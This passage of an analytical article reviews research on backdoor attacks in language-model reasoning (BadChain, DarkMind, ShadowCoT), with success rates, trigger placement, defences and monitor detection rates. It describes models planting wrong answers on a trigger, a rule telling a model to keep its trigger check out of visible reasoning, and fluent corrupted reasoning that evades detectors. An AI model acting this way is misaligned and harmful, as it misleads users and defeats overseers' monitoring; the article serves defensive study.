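| PaLM 2 | 89.1 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 78.9 | 95.7 / 81.6 | 99.9 / 66.7 | 100 / 99.9 | 63.4 / 56.0 | 88.8 / 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0 / 99.7 | 82.4 / 95.3 | 95.6 / 98.5 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 99.1 / 99.7 | 92.6 / 92.9 | 94.4 / 97.6 |

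On GPT-4, the phrase did better than the symbol on every dataset, with the largest gap on MATH (95.3% compared with 82.4%). On PaLM 2, it did worse on every dataset, and on CSQA it reached only 66.7% compared with the symbol's 99.9%. The choice of words may explain part of the gap on PaLM 2. For GSM8K and ASDiv, PaLM 2 generated a familiar idiom, which scored 14 or 15 points below the symbol. For MATH, it generated two rare words, which scored six points below. But these comparisons each involve only one phrase and one symbol, so they don't establish whether language models generally produce better triggers than people do.

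The phrase could also reduce accuracy more than the symbol on questions that contained no trigger. With the phrase in the demonstrations, Llama 2's clean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5%, a loss that a user might notice. With the symbol, it fell only to 45.8%. On GPT-4, clean accuracy barely changed with either trigger.

BadChain is only partly a generated attack, even when a language model writes the trigger phrase, because people designed the planted reasoning step. The model supplies a few words, and an attacker could easily request several phrases and test them all.

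Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. Of the four models, GPT-4 was the most accurate and the most vulnerable, and Llama 2 was the least accurate and the least vulnerable. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 don't fit this pattern. PaLM 2 had the higher average attack success rate over all the tests, even though its average accuracy across the six datasets without an attack was about 62%, compared with about 73% for GPT-3.5.

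A majority vote doesn't help much either. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Xiang and colleagues used ten replies, and the ASR was at least as high as with a single reply in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. Voting makes the model more likely to return an answer that is already common. If each reply independently has a 75% chance of giving the attacker's answer, that answer has a majority among ten replies about 92% of the time.

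### Moving the trigger

In the altered demonstrations, the trigger is at the end of the question. Xiang and colleagues also tested the symbol trigger at other positions in the new question, using GPT-4 and 100 questions from each dataset. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The figures for the end position come from the full datasets.

| Position | GSM8K | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
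|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 97.0 | 82.4 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 92.6 |
| Middle | 6.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| Beginning | 10.0 | 75.0 | 27.0 | 100 | 100 | 91.0 |

Moving the trigger symbol to the middle of GSM8K questions cut the attack success rate from 97.0% to 6.0%. The three tasks without mathematics seem unaffected, but on CSQA with the symbol in the middle, GPT-4 followed the planted step and yet gave the target answer only 22% of the time.

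An attacker who edits the question directly can put the trigger at the end. The attack is less reliable if the user or other software then adds text after the trigger. Xiang and colleagues found that about 20 test questions are enough to choose good settings, including how many demonstrations to alter.

### Shuffling the demonstrations

Because BadChain doesn't change the model, defences that inspect training data or repair weights don't apply. Xiang and colleagues instead tried to break the link between the planted step and the wrong answer. One defence shuffles the order of the reasoning steps within each demonstration, and a more drastic one shuffles all the words in those steps. The table shows GPT-4's ASR with the symbol and its accuracy with clean demonstrations, both in per cent.

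| Dataset | No defence | Steps shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 / 91.2 | 37.7 / 83.6 | 0.4 / 53.5 |
| MATH | 82.4 / 71.5 | 26.0 / 60.6 | 0.0 / 48.6 |
| ASDiv | 95.6 / 91.4 | 37.8 / 84.5 | 0.8 / 55.4 |
| CSQA | 99.6 / 86.2 | 63.4 / 86.4 | 5.3 / 82.4 |
| StrategyQA | 99.1 / 82.8 | 48.7 / 81.1 | 0.7 / 79.0 |
| Letter | 92.6 / 97.0 | 75.6 / 83.3 | 20.9 / 61.8 |

Xiang and colleagues consider both defences ineffective overall. Their judgement is fair for mathematics, where shuffling the words nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by between 23 and 38 points. It is too harsh for CSQA and StrategyQA, where shuffling lowered the ASR to 5.3% and 0.7% and reduced accuracy by less than four points.

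A simpler defence is to read the demonstrations. A prompt usually contains only a handful, and a step that multiplies a number of trees by 2.1 is easy to spot. Hu and colleagues also point out that careful inspection limits such attacks. The attacker has nowhere to plant the step if users write the demonstrations themselves or leave them out.

### A trigger inside the reasoning

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the user's question. The attacker is the developer of a customised chatbot, like those in OpenAI's GPT Store, built by giving an ordinary commercial model standing instructions. The attacker adds a rule to these instructions so that the model changes its calculation or answer whenever a certain pattern occurs in its reasoning.

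People designed the paper's five kinds of trigger. In arithmetic, an addition can make the model subtract instead, or increase one of the numbers, so that 4 + 3 gives 8. A chosen operator can also make the model multiply the final result, much as in BadChain. For other tasks, the trigger is a common word or a single letter in the reasoning, and it changes the final answer.

Some rules take effect immediately, and the error carries through every later step. Others have the model finish its normal reasoning, check it for the trigger and only then change the answer. When Guo and colleagues removed this check in a test on GPT-4o, the model wrongly applied the rule 44 times instead of 13.

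They measure how well the model recognises a trigger with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of activations in which the trigger was really present, and recall $R$ is the share of triggers that caused an activation. The score is not comparable with BadChain's ASR, which takes no account of false activations. A good F1 score can still hide quite a few of them. In the GPT-4o test, the version with the check scored 86%, with 13 false activations and two missed triggers. That implies about 46 correct activations, so more than a fifth of all activations were false.

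The table gives the F1 score for three of the triggers, followed by the share of activated cases in which the model gave the intended wrong answer, both in per cent.

| Target | Extra step, GSM8K | Common word, CSQA | Single letter, Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 92.3 / 86.5 | 61.1 / 13.4 | 84.3 / 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0 / 79.5 | 81.2 / 16.7 | 81.5 / 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 92.5 | 85.6 / 67.2 | 100 / 95.1 |
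| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 92.9 | 85.5 / 66.5 | 99.0 / 94.4 |
| o1 | 100 / 100 | 90.3 / 68.5 | 100 / 99.3 |

The two reasoning models, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the most vulnerable. DarkMind depends on the model following complicated written instructions, which stronger models generally do better. GPT-3.5 often recognised the trigger but failed to produce the wrong answer the attacker intended. The instructions also reduced Llama 3's accuracy on the Letter task from 69.0% to 31.9% when the trigger was absent. All five models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether newer models would follow such instructions or refuse them.

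The success rates for the two triggers that alter a sum are less informative because any wrong answer counts as a success. Llama 3 got 78% of MATH problems wrong without an attack, yet the trigger that swaps addition for subtraction had a success rate of only 50.4%. The attack is unlikely to have made the model more accurate, so the questions that activated the trigger may have been much easier than the rest. Whatever the reason, the 50.4% figure is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

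Even a strong model doesn't apply the rule every time. Guo and colleagues tracked when the trigger that changes a number activated in GPT-4o's reasoning on 125 GSM8K questions. It activated in about half of the first and second steps that contained an addition, and in at least 90% of later ones. Overall, 75 of 102 additions activated it.

The attacker also has little control over when the backdoor activates. A mathematics chatbot that fails on ordinary sums would probably lose its users' trust quickly. Guo and colleagues address this problem only in the sample questions shown to new users. In their tests, 23% of randomly picked samples led to reasoning that included an addition, and their selection method reduced this to 4%.

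A narrower trigger makes more sense for an attacker. In a test on code generation, GPT-4o replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one when its reasoning mentioned security. The F1 score over 50 prompts was 98.0%. The code still worked, so a user would have much more trouble noticing the change than noticing a wrong sum.

Guo and colleagues also compared DarkMind with BadChain, using the same trigger phrase in the question. DarkMind succeeded 96% of the time and BadChain about 10%, but BadChain was given only one demonstration, whereas Xiang and colleagues had used several. In a second test, on GPT-4o with a very common word as the trigger, DarkMind succeeded 93% of the time and BadChain 52%. Both results suggest that an explicit rule is more reliable than a pattern the model has to infer from examples. A rule is also easier for a platform to find, because it is written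 in plain language in the instructions. Guo and colleagues report that their rule got past the platform's checks, although they did not release the chatbot publicly.

### Training the false reasoning into the model

Hu and colleagues classify these attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning. They call BadChain active, because the model generalises a false pattern from examples, and DarkMind passive, because the model follows an inserted rule. In associative attacks, a third class, the trigger makes the model answer without reasoning. A method named Breaking of Thought, for instance, can train a model to do this.

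An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need poisoned demonstrations or suspicious instructions. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models to reason wrongly when the question contains a trigger phrase, such as an ordinary request to check the logic. Hu and colleagues class this attack as passive too, since the model follows a rule now in its weights.

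For ShadowCoT's training data, the researchers wrote some flawed solutions, collected others from datasets and model outputs, and had language models write more, each with a small mistake in one step. After a first round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewarded the target model for false reasoning that was fluent and hard to detect. People then discarded the poor examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the model again on the rest. The method changes only about 0.15% of the model's parameters, chosen because they respond strongly to the type of task.

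The complete attack also runs a separate program while the model is answering. This program compares the question with the trigger phrase, switches to the altered parameters if the two are similar enough, and pushes the model's hidden states towards the wrong answer. The attacker therefore seems to need control of both the weights and the software that runs the model. Someone who loads the weights into standard software might get a weaker backdoor or none.

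Counting any wrong final answer to a triggered question as a success, the average attack success rate exceeded 85% on all four target models. The only reasoning model among them has 1.5 billion parameters and was distilled from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that model's output.

The 94.4% in the abstract is the best result for a single model and task. Across four pairs of model and task, Zhao and colleagues report averages of 91.2% for ShadowCoT, 84.9% for DarkMind and 80.1% for BadChain. However, they give ShadowCoT's rate on Mistral-7B and GSM8K as 91.1% in this comparison but 77.4% in the main results. With the lower figure, ShadowCoT's average would be about 88%, and its lead over DarkMind would shrink from six points to about three.

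Mistral-7B's clean accuracy of 92.1% on GSM8K is also surprisingly high. Xiang and colleagues measured 49.6% for a Llama 2 model ten times its size and 91.2% for GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues may have fine-tuned Mistral on similar problems first. If so, the results might not apply to the model most people download.

A ShadowCoT backdoor is fairly specific to its task. The backdoored Mistral-7B incorrectly answered 88% to 92% of triggered questions from the dataset used in training, but only 21% to 33% of those from other datasets. Some of these wrong answers would have been ordinary mistakes, since the clean model got 8% to 14% of questions wrong.

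### Whether visible reasoning helps detection

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning should have a chance of catching a backdoor that works by corrupting that reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors on 800 triggered answers. One has the model check whether its steps support its answer, another rewords or reorders the prompt to see whether the output changes, and the third looks for improbable text. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each detector flagged.

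| Attack | Steps and answer | Changed prompt | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | 48.3 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| DarkMind | 32.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| ShadowCoT | 11.3 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Each detector caught fewer than half of BadChain's answers, although BadChain's false step is visible in the written reasoning. ShadowCoT's reasoning was the most fluent, with an average perplexity of 24.7 compared with 41.9 for BadChain's, which is probably why the third detector usually missed it.

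The DarkMind row may not describe the attack that Guo and colleagues built, which uses written instructions. Zhao and colleagues made their own version and describe DarkMind as altering the model's internal representation of tokens. Hu and colleagues describe it as using examples in the prompt.

The table also lacks false alarm rates, which are needed to judge a detector over many answers, where even a low detection rate per answer can be useful. If flags are independent, a detector that catches 11.3% of ShadowCoT's answers will flag at least one of 20 about 91% of the time. But if its false alarm rate were 5%, it would also flag at least one of 20 clean answers 64% of the time. An investigator would therefore have to compare a chatbot's rate of flags with the rate for clean answers instead of reacting to a single flag.

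The reasoning a user sees may also omit the part that reveals the attack. DarkMind's original instructions made GPT-4o write out its check for the trigger, which noticeably changed the mix of words in its replies. When Guo and colleagues told the model to keep the check out of its output, the mix of words became almost normal. The F1 score fell only from 85.6% to 82.8%, and the success rate from 67.2% to 64.5%.

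In one of the paper's examples, o1 works out the correct solution and then considers whether to activate the backdoor. A monitor that could read this reasoning would have strong evidence of tampering that is missing from the final explanation. A provider that can read all of the reasoning is therefore better able to detect the backdoor than a user who sees an edited version.

Guo and colleagues also tried to make the altered explanation resemble the clean one, and the two had an average similarity of 99.6% on o1. A high score is easy to get because the measure compares the general meaning of two texts, and changing one number in a long solution hardly affects it. A calculator would catch an arithmetic error such as 4 + 3 = 8, but it would miss a swapped operator, because 36 − 16 = 20 is correct arithmetic even when the problem calls for addition. A monitor would have to work out which operation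 the problem requires to catch that error.

Zhao and colleagues found cases in which every step of the written reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong, especially on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B and the DeepSeek distillation. A monitor should easily find this contradiction. Attacks that skip the reasoning leave no steps to check, and Hu and colleagues think they can evade this type of defence. But if a model normally reasons at length, a sudden answer with no reasoning is itself suspicious.

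BadChain and DarkMind leave the model's weights unchanged, so a defender could check for them without judging the reasoning. The defender would ask the same model the same question with and without the outside demonstrations or instructions, then compare the answers. Repeated disagreement would suggest that the prompt is the cause. This check would not expose ShadowCoT, whose backdoor is in the weights, unless the defender also had a clean copy of the model.
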